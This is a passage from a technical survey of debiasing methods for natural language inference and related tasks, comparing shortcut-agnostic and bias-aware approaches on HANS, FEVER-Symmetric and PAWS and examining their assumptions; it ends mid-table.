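Evidence from natural text is weaker. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that product of experts with a word-overlap model raised BERT's HANS accuracy from 63.8% to 71.0%, but lowered its accuracy from 73.9% to 70.1% on a test set where surface cues point to the wrong label. That set has only about 370 examples, so the drop amounts to 14 more errors. Reweighting with a model that used only sentence lengths caused a larger drop, lowering HANS accuracy to 56.9%.

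Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the overlap, hypothesis-cue and sentence-length shortcuts together. Multiplying the three example weights gave 54.6% on HANS, well below ordinary training, while adding all three biased models to one product of experts gave 61.5%. Training three separately reweighted models and combining their predictions gave 72.5%. Detecting several shortcuts may not be enough if a single loss down-weights too much of the data, although the length model could have caused much of the drop. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports a better result from covering many shortcuts with rewritten text. Training on all 12 of its rewrite types gave 64.7% on HANS, compared with 62.8% for types chosen from the model's mistakes and 59.0% for ordinary training.

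A text experiment could settle whether debiasing with a weak proxy also reduces reliance on one shortcut while increasing reliance on another. Researchers would plant two independent shortcuts that a model learns at different speeds, then train a small or undertrained proxy without specifying either shortcut. They would measure how much the proxy relies on each shortcut, and how much the main model does before and after debiasing. For comparison, they would repeat the debiasing with biased models deliberately built to use one or both shortcuts. If the main model's reliance on both shortcuts falls, the weak proxy has not caused the failure. If the proxy doesn't use the slower shortcut and the main model's reliance on it rises, the failure also occurs when the shortcuts are unknown. Measuring the proxy alone is not enough because UrbanCars shows that debiasing with a proxy that relies equally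 on both shortcuts can still weaken only one of them.

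## How close these methods come to bias-aware debiasing

Bias-aware debiasing is the obvious standard for judging these methods, because it uses many of the same losses but starts from a known shortcut. Researchers can only compare the two on shortcuts they already know, so they withhold one from the method and then test on the challenge set built for it.

### Gains on the challenge sets

The table gives gains in points over plain BERT. Where a slash separates two figures, the second is with annealing. Many of the bias-aware scores come from earlier papers, and for those the figure in brackets is the gain over the earlier paper's plain BERT.

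| Challenge set | Method not told the shortcut | Gain | Bias-aware counterpart | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Utama and colleagues, reweighting | 7.1 / 8.2 | Word-overlap model | 7.7 (6.8) |
| HANS | Utama and colleagues, product of experts | 7.0 / 5.3 | Word-overlap model | 6.4 (5.5) |
| HANS | Utama and colleagues, confidence regularisation | 6.2 / 5.6 | Word-overlap model | 7.6 (8.0) |
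| HANS | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, bag-of-words list | 7.6 | List from a word-overlap model | 6.6 |
| HANS | Clark and colleagues, MCE | 3.4 | Word-overlap model | 6.9 (5.5) |
| Hard MNLI examples | Clark and colleagues, MCE | 2.0 | Hypothesis-only model | 4.2 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | Sanh and colleagues, product of experts | 4.8 | Claim-only model | 11.1 (9.8) |
| FEVER-Symmetric | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, bag-of-words list | 3.3 | Claim-only model | 2.8 (2.6) |
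| PAWS, accuracy | Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, bag-of-words list | 14.3 | Word-overlap model | 5.3 (5.5) |
| PAWS, F1 on non-duplicates | Utama and colleagues, reweighting | 52.3 / 44.2 | Word-overlap model | 33.6 |

On HANS, methods that don't use knowledge of the word-overlap shortcut mostly do about as well as methods that do. BERT reached 70.5% with the bag-of-words list of forgettable examples and 69.5% with a list from a model built for HANS. The second list has about 200,000 examples, three times as many as the first, so the second round of training with it was closer to ordinary training. That may be why MNLI accuracy fell less with the second list, to 83.9% rather than 83.1%.

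The clearer disadvantage of not knowing the shortcut is lower in-distribution accuracy. With product of experts, Utama and colleagues' self-debiased model scored about two points lower on MNLI than the bias-aware version, which targets word overlap. On QQP, its F1 score on duplicates was 77.4, compared with 84.3 for the bias-aware version. The larger PAWS gain on non-duplicates has the same cause. Self-debiased reweighting lost five points on PAWS duplicates, while the bias-aware version gained one.

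Models with similar overall accuracy on HANS can also behave differently. Sanh and colleagues report that product of experts with a word-overlap model scored 64.7% on entailments and 71.2% on non-entailments, while their own version, with TinyBERT as the proxy, scored 81.1% and 56.4%. The averages are within a point of each other, but the bias-aware word-overlap method corrects more of the shortcut's errors and rejects more true entailments.

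### The upper bound for Mixed Capacity Ensembles

To estimate how much MCE could gain if its small model captured exactly the target shortcut, Clark and colleagues replaced that model with one built by hand to use only that shortcut. MCE achieved 85% of the estimated gain on visual question answering, 47% on the hard MNLI examples and 17% on the animal photographs.

Bias-aware debiasing is only an approximate upper bound, since MCE beat it on two of the three sets of coloured digits. It can also greatly reduce in-distribution accuracy. On MNLI, the hypothesis-only model raised accuracy on the hard examples to 79.8% but lowered in-distribution accuracy from 84.3% to 76.9%, while MCE lowered it only to 83.3%. On the animal photographs, in-distribution accuracy was 78.4% with bias-aware debiasing and 90.1% with MCE.

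Knowing a shortcut helps most when the test targets that shortcut. The hypothesis-only model was not built for the shortcut that HANS tests, and it raised HANS accuracy by only 1.2 points, about a third of MCE's gain.

### The gap to group DRO

For worst-group accuracy, the usual standard is group DRO, which receives group labels for the training data. *Just Train Twice* reports closing 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, averaged over four datasets. Its scores give the share for each one:

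| Dataset | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.7 | 48% |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 69.9 | 95% |
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 86.7 | 91.4 | 75% |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 81% |

Waterbirds and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, are image datasets. The average for the two text datasets, CivilComments and MNLI, is 72%, but their results are very different. *Just Train Twice* notes that balancing the labels does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments, so the 95% there is little evidence of finding a shortcut. Group DRO is also a weak standard on CivilComments because it can't directly handle the test's 16 overlapping groups and was trained on four broader ones instead. That leaves MNLI, where Just Train Twice closed about half the gap, but Idrissi and colleagues found no gain when they repeated the test.

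Cross-risk minimisation does better by this measure. Pezeshki and colleagues' scores imply that it closes about 76% of the gap on both text datasets without using group labels, even for tuning. But their group DRO score on MNLI is 73.4%, four points lower than the one in *Just Train Twice*, which makes the gap easier to close. The group DRO score depends on how the model is trained. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares its method on CivilComments with group DRO using early stopping, which it describes as the most competitive version.

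### Accuracy on other datasets

A bias-aware method could do well on HANS by learning something that helps only on HANS. To test for this, Utama and colleagues took models trained on MNLI with confidence regularisation and ran them on four other inference datasets without adjusting any settings. The table shows plain BERT's accuracy and how much each method changes it.

| Training | SICK | RTE | GLUE diagnostic set | SciTail |
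|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 55.2 | 63.6 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| Told about word overlap | +1.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +1.4 |
| Self-debiased | +3.0 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Self-debiased, annealed | +2.1 | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The self-debiased model beat plain BERT on all four datasets, while the bias-aware model, which was designed to correct for word overlap, did worse than BERT on two. Utama and colleagues take this as evidence that addressing several shortcuts at once generalises better than targeting one. The pattern fits that explanation, but the average gains are small, at 1.1 points for self-debiasing and 0.4 for the bias-aware model. Without SICK, the self-debiased gain falls to about 0.4. Utama and colleagues don't report how much these scores vary between runs.

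The choice of loss may matter more than the source of the biased model. The test on the GLUE diagnostic set used only confidence regularisation, which changes the model least of the three losses. In Sanh and colleagues' transfer test, product of experts lowered accuracy on the same set by six points.

Korakakis and colleagues ran a broader test on GLUE-X, which evaluates models on data from sources they weren't trained on. Across six tasks, plain BERT averaged 69.3%, product of experts with a small proxy 69.5% and minimax training 69.9%. Gains of seven to ten points on HANS therefore don't translate into much better accuracy on other data.

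### Problems with the published comparisons

Copying scores between papers has distorted some of these results. FEVER-Symmetric has two versions, and plain BERT usually scores 55% to 58% on the first and 63% to 65% on the second. Utama and colleagues use a plain BERT baseline of 63.1%, which *DBR* lists under the second version. They took their bias-aware score for product of experts, 66.2%, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues. Plain BERT scored 56.5% in that earlier paper, so the 66.2% almost certainly belongs to the first version. The bias-aware gain therefore appears to be 3.1 points instead of 9.8, close to the 2.1 to 2.7 points from self-debiasing.

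Scores copied from earlier papers can also mislead. *DBR* lists Utama and colleagues' reweighting score of 68.6% on HANS next to a plain BERT score of 62.4%, but their own plain BERT scored 61.5%, so the apparent gain shrinks from 7.1 points to 6.2. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) takes many baselines from earlier papers and lists group DRO at 77.7% on CivilComments and 69.9% on MNLI. *Just Train Twice* has the same two figures, but the datasets have apparently been swapped.

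HANS scores also vary widely between random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In Sanh and colleagues' six runs, plain BERT's accuracy on non-entailments averaged 26.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. For product of experts, the standard deviation was 5.9 points on non-entailments and 8.1 on entailments. Debiasing raised the non-entailment score by 30 points, which is clearly more than seed variation would explain.

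Overall HANS accuracy is steadier, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 points in most of these studies. With a standard deviation of 1.3 points and five runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Most of the differences between self-debiased and bias-aware models in the first table are less than twice that, so we can't tell from them which kind of model is better. The small test sets add more uncertainty. The first version of FEVER-Symmetric has 717 examples and the PAWS test set has 677, so a three-point gain on either is about 20 examples.

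The methods also used different amounts of information for tuning, ranging from the training data alone (Utama and colleagues) to group labels on the validation set (Just Train Twice). Reaching the same score with less information is a better result, but a table of scores does not show how much information each method used.

Finally, a challenge set tests only a shortcut that someone has already found. This favours bias-aware methods, since their biased model targets that shortcut. If a method that uses a proxy model also reduces reliance on an unknown shortcut, the challenge set doesn't measure that improvement. Good results on HANS also don't show that the method would find an unknown shortcut, which may be harder for a weak model to learn.

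### Comparisons in the same set-up

Korakakis and colleagues avoid the copying problem by training BERT-base themselves, five times with each method. The in-distribution column is the average over MNLI, FEVER and QQP. The stress tests are additional test sets designed to expose weaknesses, and their results are also averaged over the three tasks.

| Training | In-distribution | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS | Stress tests |
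|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.8 | 62.4 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 63.1 |
| Product of experts, bias-aware | 86.5 | 69.7 | 61.9 | 51.3 | 63.1 |
| Confidence regularisation, bias-aware | 87.2 | 71.9 | 62.4 | 52.7 | 63.9 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 72.5 | 64.1 | 52.9 | 64.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 86.8 | 71.8 | 62.3 | 52.5 | 64.2 |
| Product of experts, small proxy | 85.9 | 71.8 | 62.1 | 53.2 | 64.0 |
| Minimax training | 85.6 | 72.4 | 62.6 | 53.8 | 64.3 |
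| Interpolated learning | 87.4 | 75.6 | 68.7 | 56.9 | 68.9 |

The two versions of product of experts are the most direct comparison. On FEVER-Symmetric, the bias-aware version gains 6.0 points and the small-proxy version gains 6.2, so the twofold difference between the original papers' results disappears. On HANS and PAWS, the small-proxy version is about two points ahead. It loses slightly more in-distribution accuracy, as in the older results. Apart from interpolated learning, the methods that don't require knowing the shortcut do about as well on the challenge sets as the bias-aware ones.

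Interpolated learning beats every other method in the table, including group DRO, on all three challenge sets. Group DRO is therefore not an upper limit on performance, even though it uses more information.

Interpolated learning mixes each example that the proxy model gets right with one that it gets wrong, but some of the benefit doesn't depend on how the examples are paired. Mixup, an older method that mixes random pairs of examples and their labels, achieved about half of interpolated learning's gain on HANS, raising accuracy to 69.3%.

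The choice of proxy model hardly matters for interpolated learning. HANS accuracy stayed between 74.8% and 75.6% with proxies from BERT-tiny to BERT-large, with an undertrained BERT-base, and with the main model's own early mistakes. This is an advantage over product of experts, where a proxy of the wrong size can ruin the main model. Interpolated learning took five hours to train on MNLI, compared with four for ordinary training and eight for Just Train Twice. It also did better on GLUE-X, averaging 72.4%.

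Two of the supporting tests are harder to believe. Korakakis and colleagues report that the proxies identify 93% to 97% of the true counterexamples, while the error set in *Just Train Twice* contained only 67% of the worst group on MNLI. The two papers may define the target examples differently. Korakakis and colleagues also report that giving 5% of the training examples a wrong label lowered ordinary MNLI accuracy from 84.9% to 41.8%. That drop is remarkably large for so little noise, so the method's better score in this test, 64.8%, needs replication.

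Other recent comparisons don't all agree. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, product of experts with automatically named shortcuts outperformed Just Train Twice on HANS with both BERT and RoBERTa. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its automatic method outperformed plain fine-tuning on both HANS and PAWS, while RAZOR did worse than plain fine-tuning on PAWS. The paper classes RAZOR as using prior knowledge, although RAZOR receives no description of a particular shortcut.

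### When counterexamples are scarce

A description of the shortcut helps most when the training data contain few counterexamples. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on 10,000 examples, 99% of which followed a shortcut. In two tasks, the shortcut was a planted cue in film reviews, either capital letters or a speaker's name. In the third, it was word overlap in MNLI.

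Just Train Twice changed accuracy on shortcut-free or balanced data by between −1.7 and +2.1 points. The first model made too few mistakes to guide the second. Llama got only seven training examples wrong in the capital-letters task and 92 in the word-overlap task. Even repeated five times, those 92 make up about 4% of the training data.

Singh's own method penalises a model for representing the shortcut and the task in similar directions, so it requires the shortcut to be identified in advance. It had almost no effect on the speaker cue but improved accuracy on the other two tasks for both models. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points and come from a single seed, so they also need replication.

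*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an arithmetic case with no counterexamples. In each training example, the answer is two more than the first number and two less than the second, so the inputs 3 and 7 give 5. Both rules fit every example, so a proxy model's mistakes can't show which one is intended.

Their method describes the intended rule in a sentence. It trains on every example with no description, with the correct description and with a misleading one, and combines the three losses:

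$$L = L_0 + \lambda\,(L_+ - \gamma L_-)$$

The minus sign discourages the model from giving the training answer when it has the misleading description. At test time the model receives no description. When the first number was the relevant one, Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.3%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary training. When the second number was relevant, it scored 100%, compared with 34.7% for ordinary training.

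Even when the shortcut is known, debiasing doesn't always eliminate a model's reliance on it. In one medical task, early suggestions of a diagnosis were correct in 70% of the training examples that included them, but misleading at test time. A bias-aware method raised accuracy with misleading suggestions from 37.0% to 45.2%, still 23 points below its accuracy without them.

### Scores of larger models without debiasing

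Larger models score higher on the challenge sets even with ordinary training. Korakakis and colleagues fine-tuned models of several sizes and report their accuracy with ordinary training and with interpolated learning:

| Model | Parameters | HANS, ordinary / interpolated | PAWS, ordinary / interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 62.4 / 75.6 | 33.8 / 56.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 350 million | 61.2 / 67.8 | 44.9 / 54.3 |
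| BERT-large | 340 million | 73.8 / 78.2 | 42.9 / 59.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 74.7 / 80.1 | 45.4 / 60.5 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 77.8 / 82.9 | 50.1 / 63.9 |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 78.9 / 84.5 | 51.2 / 65.1 |

Moving from BERT-base to BERT-large raises HANS accuracy by 11 points, a larger gain than most debiasing methods achieve with BERT-base. Factors other than size also matter, since GPT-2 medium is as large as BERT-large but scores 13 points lower. Debiasing still helps the larger models, but interpolated learning adds only four to seven points on HANS, at most about half its gain with BERT-base.

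PAWS remains much harder. Even the debiased T5-3B, at 65.1%, scores below a constant answer.

These are all older models. In Sun and colleagues' prompting test, Qwen3-235B, a newer model from 2025, scored at best 79.8% on HANS, about the same as T5-3B after ordinary fine-tuning. The strongest current models may do considerably better.

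## What the methods assume about shortcuts

Methods that use a weak model's mistakes to find an unknown shortcut depend on four assumptions:

1. Shortcuts are simpler than the task, so models learn them sooner.
2. The proxy model has learned the shortcuts but not the task.
3. The proxy model's errors are counterexamples, not mislabelled or merely difficult examples.
4. The training data contain enough counterexamples for the main model to learn from.

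The known shortcuts in MNLI fit these assumptions reasonably well. But researchers developed and tested most of the methods on those same shortcuts, so the results provide little evidence of how often the assumptions hold elsewhere.

### Shortcuts are simpler than the task

In their paper on Mixed Capacity Ensembles, Clark and colleagues argue that any good model of language needs some minimum complexity because it has to consider all the relevant parts of the input and how they correspond. A very simple pattern is therefore unlikely to generalise. They concede that some shortcuts may be complex, but expect those to do less harm because models are less prone to learn them.

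*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports the first part of this argument with a proof for a simplified model of a neural network. Early in training, the network learns a shortcut faster than the intended feature if the shortcut is frequent and gives the stronger signal.

The claim that complex shortcuts do less harm is more doubtful. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. One function of the string determines the label, and another, computed from different positions, acts as the shortcut, so the complexity of each can be set separately. The simplest shortcuts delayed learning of the intended feature most, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature delayed it substantially.

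Their analysis helps explain why. Suppose the shortcut agrees with one of two labels in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, and the network has already learned to give the indicated label a probability of $\lambda$. A biased example then pushes the network with strength $1-\lambda$ and a counterexample with strength $\lambda$. Without a shortcut, every example would push with strength 1/2. The average push towards the intended feature, relative to training without a shortcut, is

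$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda) + (1-\lambda)\lambda}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

The formula gives 0.36 when the shortcut is right 90% of the time and 0.04 when it is right 99% of the time. It doesn't include the shortcut's complexity, which affects only how early the slowdown begins.

Natural text also contains shortcuts that are more abstract than a negation word. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied sentiment classifiers that associate a topic with a label, for example by treating reviews about food as positive. They used GPT-4o to label the main concept in each review. They then trained classifiers on reviews whose concepts predicted the sentiment most strongly, and tested them on other concepts with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The table gives accuracy.

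| Dataset and model | Ordinary, same concepts | Ordinary, balanced concepts | RAZOR, balanced concepts | CURE, balanced concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 84.0 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| IMDB, MPNet | 87.3 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 81.5 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 88.5 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 83.5 |
| Yelp, DistilBERT | 94.8 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Yelp, MPNet | 92.8 | 89.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 93.8 | 89.3 | 89.5 | 91.5 |

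Ordinary training lost two to ten points on the balanced concepts, although some of that loss may come from the change of topic itself. RAZOR, which rewords the training texts, didn't help on IMDB. CURE trains a small network to remove information about the concept from the language model's representation. A second network has to reconstruct the original representation from the result, which makes the first less likely to remove other information. CURE raised accuracy in all six cases, but it depends on concept labels from GPT-4o.

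Kocak and colleagues did not test a weak proxy model on the "food" shortcut, though such a model might well detect it. An abstract concept like food is hard to write a rule for, but a model that ignores word order can recognise a restaurant review from its vocabulary.

Links between sentence structure and subject matter are probably a harder case. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a syntactic template as a frequent sequence of parts of speech. In one example from the paper, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but no meaning.

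To study this under controlled conditions, they fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each subject area had its own neutrally worded template, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so the template was the main clue to the subject area. They then tested whether the models could still complete the facts when the template came from another area.

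| Model size (parameters) | Same area's template | Same template, key words replaced by antonyms | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93% | 90% | 42% |
| 7 billion | 92% | 90% | 51% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 93% | 40% |

Replacing key words with antonyms barely changed accuracy, while changing the template cut it by about half. The largest model was no more robust than the smallest. The models did make some use of the words, since accuracy fell below 25% when random words filled the correct template.

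The effect varies among models without this fine-tuning. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo-2-7B scored 85% with reworded prompts that kept the task's usual template and 48% with a template from another area. Llama-4-Maverick's score on an inference task fell only from 84% to 81% in the same kind of test.

A weak proxy model would probably struggle to find this shortcut. The template indicates what kind of answer to give, but the model still needs to know which country Paris is in. A small model without that knowledge would fail on both biased examples and counterexamples, so its errors wouldn't separate them. Clark and colleagues' argument that models rarely learn complex shortcuts also weakens as the main models become more capable.

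### The proxy model has not learned the task

Early stopping works best if a model learns the whole shortcut before it learns anything about the task. This happened in Qiu and colleagues' experiments with parity functions, which multiply together the values at several positions in a string. The network learned the shortcut, a parity of four positions, long before it learned the task, a parity of ten. Just Train Twice and a similar method, SPARE, could then use an early model to identify most of the counterexamples to the shortcut.

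It did not happen with staircase functions, which check whether a sum of increasingly long products is at least zero:

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + \dots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d \ge 0$$

A network can learn such a function one term at a time. When both the shortcut and the intended feature had this form, the network learned both at once, so no early checkpoint had learned only the shortcut. Qiu and colleagues consider this setup closer to real data because its training curves look more like those from real data.

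Qiu and colleagues measured how well the methods found the counterexamples by dividing the number of examples in both the predicted and the true set by the number in at least one of them. The score stayed below 0.5, which means that two sets of equal size would share fewer than two thirds of their members. A method with a low score can still help, since Just Train Twice's error set on MNLI weakens the negation shortcut even though most of its examples are not counterexamples. But in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, repeating the selected examples did not improve worst-group accuracy. They conclude that the usual benchmarks favour these methods because the shortcuts in those benchmarks are much simpler than the tasks.

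A proxy model that has learned too much of the task can ruin the main model, as Sanh and colleagues' experiments with larger proxies showed. Even a very weak proxy causes a milder version of the problem, because the main model might have learned something useful from the examples the proxy gets right.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested this on MNLI and FEVER. For examples that both BERT-base and a proxy model answered correctly, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how much each deletion changed the score of the correct label. They then compared the two models' patterns of important words. They set the threshold for counting two patterns as different using 1,000 examples on which human annotators had judged whether the models relied on similar evidence.

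On MNLI, BERT-base and the proxy relied on different evidence in 32% of the examples, whether the proxy was TinyBERT or a BERT model given only the hypothesis. On FEVER, they differed in about a third of the examples when the proxy was a model given only the claim, and in close to half when it was TinyBERT. In one MNLI example, the proxy predicted contradiction mainly from the word "never". BERT-base also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis, which is much closer to the intended reasoning.

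In most of their tests, the two models differed more often when the evidence supported the claim than when it contradicted it, so Amirkhani and Pilehvar suggest taking the label into account when setting the weights. They also point out that a main model that uses different words from the proxy may be following another shortcut instead of reasoning correctly.

### The proxy model's errors are counterexamples

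A proxy model's answer counts as an error if it differs from the dataset's label, so a correct answer counts as an error when the label is wrong.

Even a few wrong labels can make up much of the error set. Suppose a two-label dataset has 100,000 examples, the shortcut indicates the true label in 95,000 of them, and 5% of all labels are wrong at random. A proxy that always follows the shortcut disagrees with the dataset on 4,750 correctly labelled counterexamples and 4,750 mislabelled biased examples, so half of the error set is mislabelled. If the shortcut is right 99% of the time, that share rises to 84%, so a stronger shortcut makes the problem worse. Just Train Twice with its usual weight would repeat each of these wrong labels six times.

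In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain why training the first model with a noise-resistant loss doesn't keep mislabelled examples out of the error set. A more resistant model is better at predicting the true labels of these examples, and those predictions count as errors because they disagree with the recorded labels. Keeping only the errors with the highest loss makes the problem worse, because those examples are the most likely to be mislabelled.

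Experiments confirm that label noise can harm these methods, but the extent depends on the method. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) reports that Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice performed worse than ordinary training when a small share of the labels was wrong. Both methods gave similar scores to correctly labelled counterexamples and mislabelled biased examples. In *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023), giving random labels to 1% of coloured digits made Learning from Failure collapse after a few training steps, while the other debiasing methods tested handled the noise without difficulty.

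One remedy is to ignore the given label and select examples on which the first model is uncertain. In *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, this separated biased examples from counterexamples whether or not their labels were correct. But the method works only if the model is uncertain about counterexamples. Utama and colleagues' proxy is confident even about many of its mistakes, so its uncertainty would separate the two groups much less well. Stromberg and colleagues note that an earlier uncertainty-based method performs worse than its competitors when the labels are mostly clean.

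Their own remedy corrects the labels first. It gives each example the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a trained model's representation, then builds the error set as usual. They report strong worst-group accuracy across a wide range of label noise levels on CivilComments and three image datasets. The correction works because examples of the same class tend to form tight clusters. However, if the representation groups examples partly by the shortcut, most neighbours of a correctly labelled counterexample could be examples that follow the shortcut, and the correction could give it the wrong label.

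Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found that this correction becomes much less effective when the wrong labels are concentrated in small groups. Their alternative doesn't use a first model's errors. They build a reference set that consists mainly of examples from the rare groups, then calculate a score $f_i$ for each training example. The score measures how much harder it would be to turn the training data into the reference set if example $i$ counted for more. The example's weight is

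$$w_i \propto e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. A mislabelled example usually looks unlike the reference examples with the same label, so it gets a low weight. Jo and colleagues report the best worst-group accuracy in their comparisons, with noise spread evenly and with noise concentrated in small groups. But the reference set requires clean labels and group labels on validation data, so someone has to know the shortcut.

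Difficult examples are harder to handle than clear labelling mistakes. Xiong and colleagues point out that many language examples have no single correct label, and that people's answers form a distribution. A proxy's "error" on such an example may be an answer that many people would give.

### How overconfidence distorts the weights

A proxy can cause harm by being too confident even if it identifies the shortcut correctly.

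If a shortcut is right on 70 of 100 examples with two possible labels, the effect of example reweighting depends on the proxy's confidence. If the proxy gives the shortcut's label its true probability of 0.70, the biased examples have a total weight of 70 × 0.30 = 21 and the counterexamples 30 × 0.70 = 21, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label. If the proxy gives that label a probability of 0.95, the totals are 3.5 and 28.5. Counterexamples then make up 89% of the weight, and the main model learns to answer the opposite of what the shortcut indicates.

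Xiong and colleagues measured this problem by comparing predicted probabilities with how often each label actually occurred. For a proxy built in Utama and colleagues' way, the average error was 7.4 points. Temperature scaling reduced it to 3.1. Dirichlet calibration, the more flexible correction, reduced it to 1.5 by computing new probabilities from the old ones:

$$\tilde b = \text{softmax}(W \ln b + v)$$

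The matrix $W$ and the vector $v$ are fitted to the labels with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the correction doesn't require knowing the shortcut.

Dirichlet calibration helped product of experts, but it was more helpful for a form of reweighting that divides each example's loss by $b_c$. With that reweighting, calibration raised MNLI accuracy from 78.7% to 81.5% and HANS accuracy from 64.7% to 68.2%. The MNLI score had a standard deviation of 4.8 points without calibration, so calibration also made training much more stable. It did not improve HANS accuracy with Clark and colleagues' version of product of experts, which already learns how much to rely on the biased model.

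Calibration helped most clearly when the bias-aware model saw only the claim in FEVER, raising accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 62.0% to 65.9%, with a standard deviation of about one point. The hypothesis-only model for MNLI was underconfident before calibration. Calibrating it lowered MNLI accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%, as the theory predicts, and left accuracy on one set of hard examples unchanged. Results on images were inconsistent.

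### The data contain enough counterexamples

In Sanh and colleagues' experiment with a planted code, debiasing worked less well as counterexamples became rarer. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, made counterexamples rare in natural data by removing the likely ones from MNLI, QQP and two newer inference datasets, ANLI and WANLI, which were designed to contain fewer shortcuts.

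They used RoBERTa-base to choose which examples to remove, in three different ways, then trained RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large on the rest. They tested these models on held-out examples of the kind they had removed. The table shows the average drop in accuracy compared with training on all the data.

| Selection method | Examples treated as counterexamples | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset cartography | Those whose correct label gets the lowest average probability during training | 10.1 |
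| Partial input | The same, but the model sees only the hypothesis or, for QQP, the first question | 15.8 |
| Minority examples | Those whose label is uncommon among similar examples | 31.8 |

To find the minority examples, they sorted the training data into ten clusters based on a fine-tuned model's representations. On MNLI and QQP, they removed every example whose label wasn't the most common in its cluster. This left 79% of MNLI and 82% of QQP. The next table shows RoBERTa-large's accuracy after this kind of removal.

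| Test set | All training data | Random subset of the same size | Minority examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI minority examples | 71.9 | 71.9 | 50.5 |
| HANS | 78.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |
| HANS, non-entailments only | 56.5 | 55.7 | 2.9 |
| QQP minority examples | 73.5 | 71.8 | 31.3 |
| PAWS | 51.5 | 49.6 | 44.5 |

The random subset did almost as well as the full data, so the losses come from which examples are missing rather than how many. On HANS, RoBERTa-large trained without the minority examples went back to answering "entailment" almost every time. This result is especially informative because the selection method used no information about word overlap. The model's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by only about two points, averaged over the three selection methods.

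The drops of 10.1 and 31.8 points differ in how well they measure reliance on shortcuts. The examples chosen by cartography are so difficult, and perhaps so often mislabelled, that models had less accuracy to lose. On ANLI, RoBERTa-large got only 14.8% of them right after training on all the data. Removing the minority examples, by contrast, is unusually severe because the cluster perfectly predicts the label in the remaining MNLI and QQP data. Some of the features that define a cluster may also be relevant to the task.

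Reif and Schwartz then restored 20% of the minority examples, about 16,000 on MNLI, which closed roughly half of the gap. Restoring more helped much less, and even restoring 70% did not bring accuracy back to its original level.

Standard debiasing hardly helped when all the minority examples were missing from training. Utama and colleagues' self-debiasing with example reweighting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 50.7% on the MNLI minority examples and from 31.3% to 33.1% on the QQP ones. Training only on the third of the examples for which the model's confidence varied most gave 51.4% and 32.5%. Training on the full data gave 71.9% and 73.5%, so including a modest number of counterexamples helped far more than either method. Reif and Schwartz didn't repeat the debiasing after restoring some of the minority examples, so it is unclear how many debiasing would need.

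The absolute number of counterexamples may matter more than their share. In Qiu and colleagues' artificial task, a network eventually learned the intended feature perfectly even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. But that network kept receiving new counterexamples, while a model fine-tuned on a fixed dataset can memorise the few counterexamples it has.

### Training data alone cannot identify the shortcut

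A more basic problem is that even unlimited data with plenty of counterexamples would not show which features belong to the task. A counterexample to one feature is an example on which another feature predicts the correct label, and either feature could be the shortcut.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, illustrate this with two features of a handwritten digit, its shape and its colour. Each feature indicates one of two labels, with the following frequencies:

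| | Colour indicates the label | Colour indicates the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape indicates the label | 63.75% | 11.25% |
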